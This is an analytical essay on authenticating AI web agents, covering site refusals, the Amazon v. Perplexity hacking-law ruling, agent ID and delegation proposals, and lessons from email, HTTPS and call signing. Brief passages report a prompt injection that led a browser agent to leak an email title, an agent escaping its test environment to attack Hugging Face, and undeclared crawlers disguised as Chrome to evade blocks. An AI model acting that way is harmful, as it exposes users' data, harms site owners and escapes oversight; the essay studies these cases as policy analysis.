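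Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for. The company is talking to Meta about how Muse should do this. Web Bot Auth could identify only the agent, while Visa's protocol could help identify both the agent and the customer.

| Company | Date of action or report | Reason or condition | Would an operator's signature be enough? |
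|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | September 20 | Security, privacy and transparency | No, Amazon already knew whose agent it was |
| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | October 17 | Security of accounts | No, they also need to know what the customer allowed |
| Yelp | October 17 | Payment for its data | Only if the operator has paid |
| Delta | October 17 | None reported | Unclear |
| Walmart | October 21 | Walmart's approval | Only if Walmart has approved the agent |
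| Home Depot | October 29 | Identity of the agent and its customer | No, but it would meet half of the condition |

Missing identification is the main obstacle only at Home Depot, which is willing to let agents in. The banks are protecting accounts, Yelp wants money, and Amazon is protecting its advertising business and its relationship with customers. These refusals are therefore weak evidence that companies distrust agents for being unauthenticated. They are better evidence that authentication will often be necessary but seldom sufficient. Yelp can't bill an operator it can't identify, and JPMorgan can't limit an agent's powers without recognising the agent.

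A few famous companies are also a poor sample of businesses. Amazon can do without the customers who insist on using Muse, but a small shop may want every customer it can get. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made through agents. Another PYMNTS report found that only 15% had product data ready for agents to read.

### Amazon sues Perplexity

Before it blocked Muse, Amazon had tried to use the law against Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its shop. Perplexity declined to add a label to the Assistant's User-Agent header that would have let Amazon identify and block it.

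Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised its Comet browser as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

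To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation and obtained information from it. It also had to show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. At first the dispute was mostly about authorisation. Perplexity had permission from the customers whose accounts the Assistant used, but not from Amazon.

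An earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, seemed to settle that question in Amazon's favour. Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, held that Power needed permission from both the users and Facebook. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that decision to grant Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit then suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, according to Retail Insight Network.

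### Who "accesses" Amazon?

On August 4, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. The judges asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all before asking whether it had permission to.

The answer depended on how the Assistant works. When a customer asks it to find a kettle, it takes a screenshot of the browser on the customer's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to click, and the customer's browser carries them out. Every request to Amazon therefore comes from the customer's computer, not from Perplexity's servers.

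The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. That word covers companies as well as people, but the judges held that it doesn't cover software. They regarded the Assistant as a tool, however advanced. They took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself, and Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's. They concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon using the Assistant.

The panel didn't overrule Power Ventures. It noted that the court in that case had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook, and that Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's site. It also considered a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant did more than that extension, but neither software company's servers communicated with the site.

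The judges also worried that, on Amazon's reading of the CFAA, customers who used the Assistant might themselves have committed a crime by conspiring with Perplexity or aiding it. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for private lawsuits, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's California claim was likely to fail for similar reasons. The state law defines access more broadly, but liability still depends on who accesses the computer or causes the access. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. It had also raised cybersecurity concerns, which did not convince the judges. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects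 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place. The case has gone back to the district court, where Amazon could still win, because the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far.

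### What if the agent runs on its operator's servers?

Suppose Maria asks two agents, a local one like Comet and a hosted one, to buy the same kettle from Amazon, with the same instructions and the same account. Under the August ruling, Maria herself accesses Amazon when she uses the local agent. With the hosted agent, a court could find that the operator accesses Amazon, and under Power Ventures the operator would then need Amazon's permission as well as Maria's.

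The judges left this possibility open by limiting their decision to the Assistant as the evidence described it. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Greater control by the operator might also change the result. Ropes & Gray therefore advises developers that designs are less risky under the CFAA if the user's device contacts the site.

This makes the ruling awkward for sites, because it gives operators a reason to prefer local agents, which are harder for sites to recognise.

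Wu argues that the browser's location is a poor test, partly because agents are moving to their operators' servers, and proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for. If Maria asked for the kettle, the operator should inherit her right to use Amazon, wherever the operator's servers are. The operator would lose that right if it used her session for its own purposes, such as collecting prices for another product.

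This would treat Maria's two agents alike, which seems right when they do the same thing. But Amazon never sees Maria's instructions, so if an agent opened 300 product pages, Amazon might not know whether she wanted a thorough comparison or the operator was building a price database. Wu acknowledges this problem and suggests that sites could examine the requests on their own servers and get the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit. Amazon can afford that, but a small shop would find it difficult.

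Still, the law might reasonably respect Amazon's refusal, since Amazon pays for its servers and plainly told Perplexity to stay away. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, takes this argument seriously but warns that site owners tend to claim more than they need when the law backs their refusals. I think the panel was right to keep a criminal law out of a dispute about shopping software, even though its test may not last.

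### What can sites still do?

The August ruling removed a court order against Perplexity, but it didn't require Amazon to let Comet in, and Amazon remained free to use technical blocks. Ten days after the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's final request, Amazon was blocking Muse without a court order.

Amazon can also enforce its terms of service. The judges noted in a footnote that their decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating its users' access by contract. The terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who send agents in breach of its rules, but Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it had closed the account of anyone using the Assistant. Amazon has probably held back because closing an account would punish a paying customer and barely affect Perplexity.

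A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. In LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data wasn't unauthorised access under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. But hiQ itself had broken the agreement. When Maria sends an agent to Amazon, the account is hers, so the site may find it easier to bring a contract claim against her than against the agent's operator.

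Sites have other ways to pursue the operator. Ropes & Gray mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property, here the site's servers). Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. He understands that the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. If so, a company can be liable for what its customers do with its tool, at least under other laws. That case would therefore be more useful than Amazon's to a railway with a reseller problem.

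Goldman also sees a danger in relying on contracts. If every site had its own rules about agents, people would have to read each site's terms before sending an agent there, or risk breaking them without knowing. Maria's agent might visit ten travel sites in a minute, and she won't have read the terms of any of them.

Competition law may eventually limit what the largest companies can refuse. AEI notes that the European Commission has opened an antitrust investigation into Meta over WhatsApp rules that restrict other companies' AI chatbots. Those rules are hard to reconcile with Meta's own complaints about the treatment of Muse. But the Commission may not find a violation, and a rule for a dominant messaging service wouldn't necessarily apply to an ordinary shop.

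### Does an agent have to identify itself?

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general law requiring agents to identify themselves to websites. The Ninth Circuit didn't create such a duty. It found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon's computers, so it didn't decide whether Perplexity's refusal to label the Assistant mattered for authorisation.

Several related laws address other problems. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. California restricts the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to mislead people into a purchase or influence their vote. Both laws protect people from being deceived by software, so they don't address an agent that places an order with a web server.

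The federal BOTS Act of 2016 forbids getting around the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits for concerts and other public events. A reseller's bot could violate the act, but the act doesn't require bots that comply with those controls to identify themselves, and it doesn't cover train tickets.

European banking law comes closest to imposing a duty to identify. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a company that reads account data or starts payments at a customer's request needs authorisation or registration, and must identify itself to the bank when it connects. An operator that offered such a service through an agent would probably have to do the same. The rules probably wouldn't cover software that Maria built and ran for her own account, because she wouldn't be providing a payment service to anyone else.

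Ropes & Gray reports growing federal and state interest in new US laws that address agents directly. For now, a US site that wants agents to identify themselves has to make identification a condition of entry, as Home Depot is doing.

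## What would authentication do for accountability?

A company that makes agents identify themselves, as Home Depot is doing, expects to be able to act when one causes trouble. Researchers made this case before most current protocols existed. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each user's session with an AI system an ID that would work like an aircraft's tail number, which links a particular plane to its maintenance and incident history.

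*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The link wouldn't have to be public, since an intermediary could hold the name and release it only for something like a legal claim. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could sign a statement of what an agent may do, in a form that sites can check.

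These researchers expect authentication to help sites trace incidents, stop one offender without blocking everyone else, warn other sites, catch impostors and confirm that a user agreed to what an agent is doing. Not all of them want it to be compulsory. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and wrote that agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

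### Three hundred false bookings

Suppose the railway lets anyone hold a seat for a day before paying. On Thursday night a hosted agent holds 300 seats on Friday's trains, under 300 different names, and pays for none of them. At 54 euros each, that is 16,200 euros' worth of tickets the railway can't sell until the holds expire. The cause could be a reseller, a prank or a fault. What the railway can do about it depends on what it knows about the agent:

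| Step | Unauthenticated agent | Agent with its operator's signature | Signature plus an ID for this user's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Staff see a surge in unpaid holds | The same | The same |
| Stop new holds | Block data-centre addresses or suspend all unpaid holds | Block the operator's agents | Block this agent only |
| Release the seats | Guess which holds are false | Cancel unpaid holds made by the operator's agents | Cancel this agent's holds |
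| Find the cause | Write to the data centre and hope for a reply | Ask the operator to search its logs | Give the operator the ID to look up |
| Warn other sites | Share addresses that someone else may use tomorrow | Name the operator | Share the ID |

The last column mostly describes the researchers' proposal, which the railway can't use yet. The closest tool available today is Cloudflare's scrambled label for each user, but it requires a login, and this agent booked as a guest.

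Delegation could have prevented most of the damage. If the railway had asked for proof that a user had authorised the agent to hold one seat, it could have refused the second hold.

### Finding whoever is responsible

Writing to an agent's operator works if the operator is honest, keeps logs and replies. *IDs for AI Systems* gives an example in which several services report the same malfunctioning agent, and its operator investigates and may shut it down. The paper acknowledges that some operators might not respond.

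Investigators can often find a culprit without a signature by using server logs, payments and court orders to trace them from one company to the next. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as good enough for individual incidents but too slow for large numbers of them. Few police forces would do this over 300 unpaid train seats. Authentication therefore adds most when a loss is too small to justify an investigation.

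Authentication may add less accountability in some of the most alarming cases. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected. Requiring agents to sign their requests might not have helped, because an operator is unlikely to have set up signing for visits it never intended.

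Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace agents without registration. An authorised investigator puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the agent's AI model to search its logs for that content. In their tests, this almost always found the right session when the operator wasn't hiding, and it remained effective when the operator was. But it can't trace an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machines. Someone who used a downloaded open-weight model to hold the 300 seats could avoid both this search and a voluntary signature.

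Sites can also recognise agent software from its connections and behaviour. In a controlled experiment on a test site, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, distinguished six agents from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy, though accuracy was much lower after only three requests. Even with perfect accuracy, the railway would learn only which software had visited, not who was running it. Anyone can run Browser Use, for example, because it is open source.

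Once a site knows who is behind an agent, it may be able to sue. Srinivasan argues that a compulsory credential check would create useful evidence, because the site's logs would record whether a visitor presented a valid credential, forged one or bypassed the check. That would help the railway sue a reseller, but it wouldn't guarantee a win, since Amazon knew whose agent Comet was and still lost its injunction.

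### Blocking one offender and warning others

If the agent that held the seats was Muse, blocking everything with its signature would shut out its millions of other users. The blog post *Your Agent Is Someone Else's Bot Problem* (tianpan.co) contrasts a crawler fleet run by one company with an agent platform that runs errands for a million users. If the site can't tell those users apart, the platform has to find the one who held the seats.

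Blocking also works best against operators with something to lose. According to tianpan.co, a fraud operation can survive a block by moving to new infrastructure, but a company with paying customers can't. Muse's users would complain if its operator lost access to the railway, while a blocked reseller could sign under a new domain.

Warning other businesses is similarly difficult. The railway can block an agent from its own site, but without a shared ID, a hotel can't tell that the same agent is now holding its rooms. A shared ID would fix this, but it would also let businesses track users across the web. Cloudflare's label avoids this tracking by being different on each domain, so the railway can't use it to warn the hotel about a particular user. The railway can warn the hotel about the operator, but the hotel might then block thousands of innocent users too.

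Somebody would also have to check the warnings, because Chan and colleagues expect in the 2025 paper that agents could produce large numbers of convincing false reports. A reseller might falsely report an honest rival.

### Impostors and stolen keys

Signatures are most effective against impostors, who can copy a bot's name but not its operator's private key. But they help the railway only if it stops accepting the name alone. If it still admits unsigned visitors that call themselves ChatGPT-User, an impostor can get in without a signature.

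A thief with the operator's key could hold the 300 seats in the operator's name. The railway would then wrongly suspect the operator, whereas an unsigned agent would leave it with no suspect. *IDs for AI Systems* warns of false accusations against people who can't afford to defend themselves, and advises investigators not to rely on an ID alone.

A genuine signature can also inspire too much confidence. Prosopo, which sells bot detection, points out in *web-bot-auth* that an agent may behave well for six months and then change because its operator adopts a new business model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Something similar could happen with agents if registration is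 easy and earns better treatment, because dishonest operators would have a strong reason to register.

### An honest agent with the wrong instructions

A genuine, correctly signed agent can still follow instructions from someone other than its user. In a prompt injection, an AI model treats text on a web page as instructions. Willison (2025) quotes a demonstration in which a browser agent was supposed to summarise a page. The page contained instructions to look up the title of the user's latest email and include it in a web address. The agent went to Gmail to do so, and if it had signed those requests, the signatures would have been valid.

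Delegation can limit the damage. South and colleagues recommend turning the user's wishes into precise permissions that ordinary software enforces, so that even an agent misled by a web page can't exceed them. If Maria's agent had permission to use only the railway's site, it couldn't open her email.

Their proof of consent works much like the mandates in Google's AP2. The user signs a digital token that sets the agent's limits, and the site checks it. But people who get too many permission requests start approving them without reading, a problem the researchers call "prompt fatigue". A user might therefore sign for 300 holds without noticing.

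Few sites can yet check a token that records a verifiable chain of delegation. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no such token in wide use. It describes agents reusing the user's access token, so a site can't tell the agent's actions from the user's. Personal Agent Protocol's signed approvals aren't available yet either.

### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough survey, covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat products that can use tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

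| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| A stable User-Agent name and published network addresses | 7 |
| A Chrome-like name and a household or local address | 6 |
| Signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies, and didn't test what the agents send. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose themselves without their developers having documented it, and many of the business platforms leave disclosure to their customers. A Chrome-like name may also be accurate, since a local agent may really be running in Chrome.

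The Index's count of one signer understates how common signing is today. The Index covers finished products and leaves out most of the services that rent browsers to developers, some of which were already signing in 2025. *AI agent bots*, a directory from Fingerprint, a company that identifies web visitors, also lists AGI Inc's browser agent, AGI Agent, as signed.

Voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth let the railway hold any operator that signs to account, whether or not others sign. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, is therefore too harsh in calling these systems ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. But voluntary signing does nothing about agents that don't sign, which probably include most of the ones the railway worries about.

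### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

A dispute in August 2025 shows what can happen when a site blocks a bot that identifies itself. Perplexity, the company behind Comet, also runs a service that answers questions by reading web pages. Some Cloudflare customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and complained that Perplexity was still getting their content.

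For *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when asked about the sites. Cloudflare concluded that when sites blocked the declared bots, Perplexity switched to a crawler that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used unlisted IP addresses. It attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this crawler, on top of 20 to 25 million from Perplexity-User. In the same test, ChatGPT-User stopped when the site refused it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler.

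Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that it fetches a page only because a user has asked a question, and doesn't store the page or train on it. It noted that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. It accused Cloudflare of confusing Perplexity's traffic with that of Browserbase, a service that rents out browsers, and said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. That would be at most 1.5% of the traffic Cloudflare attributed to the hidden crawler. Perplexity also warned of a "two-tiered internet" in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools.

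Perplexity may be right about the volume, since Cloudflare never published enough of its method for outsiders to check the count. But a mistaken count wouldn't explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. Daring Fireball (2025) observed that Perplexity's reply didn't address the charge of posing as a browser after a refusal, and Fast Company Middle East noted that the company defended bypassing robots.txt instead of denying it. The distinction between crawling and fetching for a user doesn't resolve the complaint either, because the customers who complained had specifically blocked Perplexity-User, the bot that fetches for users.

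If Browserbase and its customers had both signed their requests, Cloudflare could have identified Perplexity's, which could have settled the dispute over how many there were. Signatures wouldn't have resolved whether a site may refuse to show a user's assistant a page that it would show the user. They would have made Perplexity easier to refuse, which gives an operator in its position a reason not to sign.

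### Which harms would shrink, and which would move?

Authentication would help most when an honest operator's agent is faulty or carelessly used. The railway could get a faulty agent stopped within hours, and would have less need to block other users who share the agent's network address. Impersonation of well-known operators would also become less common on sites that require a signature.

Deliberate abuse would mostly move elsewhere. A reseller could leave its agent unsigned for as long as the railway admits unsigned visitors, or sign under a new name. If the railway blocked both, the reseller would have more reason to work through an account at a reputable operator. That would help somewhat, because the operator could close the account, and opening many new ones might be expensive. Signed agents would still be vulnerable to prompt injection, though narrower permissions would limit what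 an attacker could gain.

Authentication would move some of the work of policing users from sites to operators. Meta can see what a Muse user asked for and what the agent did on other sites, while the railway sees only 300 unpaid holds. Meta is therefore better placed to find the cause. But it has less reason to hurry, because the railway loses the revenue from the empty seats.

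## Why would a missing signature come to count against an agent?

Few honest agents sign their requests today, so a missing signature gives the railway almost no reason to suspect Maria's agent. The draft standard also gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But if most honest agents started signing, a larger share of the agents that don't sign would be dishonest, and some sites would do better to refuse them all.

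### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 agents visit a site. Thirty are abusive and never sign, and 70 are honest. If no honest agent signs either, 30% of the unsigned agents are abusive. If half the honest agents sign, 35 honest and 30 abusive agents remain unsigned, and the abusive share rises to 46%. If 90% of the honest agents sign, only 7 of them remain unsigned, and the abusive share is 81%. Those 7 now look much more suspicious, although their behavior hasn't changed.

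Whether the site should refuse them depends on what is at stake. Call the value of an honest visit V and the loss from an abusive one L. If p is the abusive share of unsigned visits, letting in one more unsigned agent is worth (1 − p)V − pL on average. This is negative, so refusal pays, when p is greater than V/(V + L). The stakes below are invented too:

| Site | V | L | Refusal pays above an abusive share of | Honest agents that must sign first |
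|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway with empty seats | 2 | 1 | 67% | More than 55 of 70 |
| Clothes shop | 1 | 1 | 50% | More than 40 |
| Electronics shop | 1 | 2 | 33% | More than 10 |
| Bank | 1 | 10 | 9% | None |

A bank gains little when a customer's agent checks a balance and can lose a lot from one fraudulent transfer, so it refuses unsigned agents before any agent signs. This is a good reason to expect banks to move first. The same reasoning applies to different pages of one site. Help Net Security reports that companies may leave public content open to AI traffic while restricting logins and transactions more.

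A shop can be in a similar position to the bank. If it makes 6 euros on a pair of headphones and loses 54 on a chargeback, its threshold is 10%, assuming every abusive order ends in a chargeback. But the shop can reduce its losses by sending buyers through their bank's extra check.

One site's refusal can lead to another's. If banks turn away unsigned agents, some operators will start signing to get in, and the same signature works everywhere. Once more than 10 of the 70 honest agents sign, the electronics shop gains by refusing unsigned agents, which gives more operators a reason to sign. The clothes shop and eventually the railway may then refuse unsigned agents too.

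A site also loses less by refusing agents if the customers then come back themselves. If half the people whose agents the railway refuses buy the ticket themselves, the railway loses 1 on average, instead of 2, for each honest agent it refuses. Refusing then becomes worthwhile once 40 honest agents have signed, instead of 55.

### Abusers who sign and people who don't

The example assumes that abusers never sign, but signing is easy for anyone with a domain. If abusive and honest agents signed at the same rate, 30% of unsigned visits would be abusive no matter how many agents signed, and a missing signature wouldn't be evidence of abuse. DataDome's *web-bot-auth* gives the example of a verified agent that hoards stock so that other customers can't buy it.

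If even a few abusive agents sign, the bank should refuse signed agents as well. Suppose half the honest agents sign, and so do 4 of the 30 abusive ones. About 10% of signed visits are then abusive, which is above the bank's threshold of 9%. This helps explain why banks want to know what the customer has allowed an agent to do, and not just who runs it.

People cause a bigger problem, because they don't sign their requests either. The railway can't refuse every unsigned visitor, so it first has to decide which ones look automated. Suppose the 100 agents arrive at a checkout with 9,900 people. The site's software recognises every agent but mistakes 1% of the people for agents. If 90% of honest agents sign, the unsigned visitors that look automated are 30 abusive agents, 7 honest agents and 99 people. Only 22% of them are abusive, compared with 81% when people weren't counted.

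Even if every honest agent signed, the bank would still gain from refusing this group, but the railway would lose. So at sites like the railway, more signing won't justify refusal unless the software also gets better at recognising people.

Instead of refusing unsigned agents, the railway could send a code to the user's phone. Suppose this stops 80% of abusive visits and puts off 10% of honest ones. If we again leave people out of the calculation, the check is better than letting all the agents in, even when none of them sign (a gain of 120 against 110). It is also better than refusal until only 3 of the 70 honest agents are still unsigned. A missing signature will therefore probably lead to extra checks long before it leads to refusal.

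### Proving quality and proving a name

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a similar problem, in which sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers assume the average and pay 50, so sellers above 50 do better by proving their quality. Buyers then know that the silent sellers average 25 and pay them only that, so sellers above 25 prove their quality too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by proving their quality.

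Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process stops early if disclosure is costly. Suppose proof costs 10. A seller with a quality of 20 is left with 10 after paying for it. If everyone below 20 stays silent, staying silent also brings in 10, because their average quality is 10. Sellers below 20 therefore don't disclose, and buyers can't tell the worst of them from those for whom proof is too expensive.

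Signing is a small burden for a large hosted operator, and checking a signature takes a site little time. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for publishing and enforcing a site's terms for automated visitors, reports that signature checking and the proposal's other checks together added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request. But signing can reduce the privacy of a local agent's user, and a hobbyist who signs has to maintain a domain and keep a key safe. Some honest agents will therefore stay unsigned even when sites treat them worse for it, so a site that refuses all unsigned agents will always turn some honest ones away.

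The comparison with sellers is limited because a seller's proof shows how good the product is, while a signature shows only whose agent it is. A name becomes evidence of quality once it has a track record, but an operator with a bad record can take a new name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, studied communities where anyone can escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. They found that a lot of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from members with established reputations. Under their assumptions, no other arrangement supports significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning offenders.

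Suppose a reseller can make 200 euros from the railway before it gets blocked, and a new domain costs 10. The reseller will profit from coming back under a new name unless restrictions on new domains cost it at least another 190 euros. The railway might, for example, limit new operators to one ticket a day for their first months, but an honest startup would face the same limit. Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, which would let sites trust newcomers at once but keep out those with little to gain from joining. So signing may not help a new agent operator much at first.

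### How proof became compulsory elsewhere

Email, websites and American phone calls have all gone through a similar change, and in each case somebody with power over access forced it.

Email has had a version of signed requests since 2007. The sender's server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature with a key published under the sender's domain. For years, senders could ignore this and still reach most inboxes. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from bulk senders, which Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines as those sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft adopted the same threshold for its consumer email services in May 2025. Google tightened enforcement that November and may now temporarily or permanently reject messages that break its rules.

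Few bulk senders can do without customers who use Gmail, so Google could insist on authentication. It also introduced its requirements gradually. It first required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, and later set stricter rules for the largest senders.

For websites, the proof is a certificate showing that a server controls its domain. Browsers need this certificate to make an encrypted HTTPS connection. Site owners usually had to pay for certificates until the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began giving them away in late 2015. Chrome started labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" in January 2017, and extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018. The share of pages that Chrome users loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% in 2020,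 according to Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*.

Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would ask for the user's permission before first opening a public site without HTTPS. This stronger warning comes more than a decade after certificates became free, and the user can still choose to open the site.

Free certificates made the warnings easier to justify. When certificates cost money, a site might have lacked one only because a volunteer ran it with no budget. Once certificates were free and software could install them automatically, site owners had fewer good reasons to go without one. In Verrecchia's terms, Let's Encrypt removed most of the cost of disclosure. Some engineers want something similar for agents, with a registry that publishes keys for small operators that can't easily host their own.

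American phone companies had to sign calls because of the TRACED Act, which Congress passed in 2019 to combat robocalls, automated calls that often display a false number. Large carriers had to start by June 30, 2021. The caller's phone company attaches a signature with one of three grades. According to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an A means that the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C usually means it neither knows the customer nor has verified that right.

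The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, also keeps a database of companies that have certified what they do against robocalls. Other phone companies may accept calls only from those in the database. In August 2025, the FCC (2025) removed over 1,200 companies for failing to keep their certifications accurate, which effectively cut them off from the American phone network. The exclusion applies to companies rather than individual calls, so an unsigned call from a listed company can still go through.

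This may be the most likely model for agents. A content delivery network could require every operator to register and answer complaints, but still accept some unsigned requests from operators it knows.

### Did abuse fall?

Google says the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75% after it first required authentication. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports a 65% reduction after the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer messages that year. Valimail sells email authentication, but the figures come from Google.

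They measure compliance, however, not spam. A spammer with a domain can authenticate every message, so the 2024 rules also require bulk senders to make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, according to EmailCloud's *2024*. The complaint limit deals with spam more directly, and authentication supports it by showing which domain the complaints are about.

The spread of HTTPS has made it much harder to eavesdrop on people or alter a page on its way to them. But it did little to prevent fraudulent websites, since criminals could use free certificates too. According to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, about three-quarters of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by the end of 2019.

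The results for phone calls are the most discouraging. The FCC cites an analysis of 12,900 illegal calls that displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half were graded A or B. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 robocalls with falsified numbers and a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice. The phone company that grades a call earns money from the customer who makes it, so it has little incentive to be strict.

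A call's grade still gives some information about whether it is a robocall. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 1.6% of A-level calls were robocalls, against 7.8% of C-level calls. The data comes from calls to hundreds of phone companies that use TransNexus products. TransNexus sells call-signing software, so it has an interest in showing that signing works. Its result is compatible with the FCC's evidence because A is by far the most common grade, so even a low rate of abuse adds up to many bad calls.

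The TransNexus data also give a rough test of whether a missing signature is informative. Robocalls were 3.2% of all calls. Weighting each grade by how common it is gives a rate of about 2.9% for graded calls, which implies a rate of about 3.5% for the rest, most of them unsigned. This assumes that the 3.2% figure covers unsigned calls, which TransNexus doesn't make clear. If it does, an unsigned call is only slightly more likely to be a robocall than a signed one. We would expect this from the example with 100 agents if many honest callers don't sign and many abusive ones do.

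Five years after the deadline for large carriers to start signing calls, only 54.8% of calls to TransNexus's customers arrived with a signature. One reason is that signatures work only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. TNS (2025), which sells call-authentication services, found a higher rate among the biggest American providers, with 84% of the traffic between them signed in the first half of that year. In a May 2026 statement, an FCC commissioner described "uneven results that undermine consumer trust in verified calls".

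### Who paid for the new rules?

Most of the harm to honest users came from situations the rule-makers didn't anticipate. Private sites, such as a router's settings page on a home network, have trouble getting certificates because the same local name can refer to different devices on different networks. According to Cloudwards, these sites are now the largest source of unencrypted connections. Chrome's new permission request covers only public sites, so it doesn't affect them.

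Convo, which provides sign-language interpreting for phone calls, told the FCC it was worried that its users' calls might get a C grade. Phone companies could then block the calls or label them as spam, leaving Deaf callers unable to reach people. The FCC reports this as a concern and gives no figures for how often it happens. Still, the example shows how a grade meant for unknown callers can end up on people who depend on an intermediary, as agents' users do.

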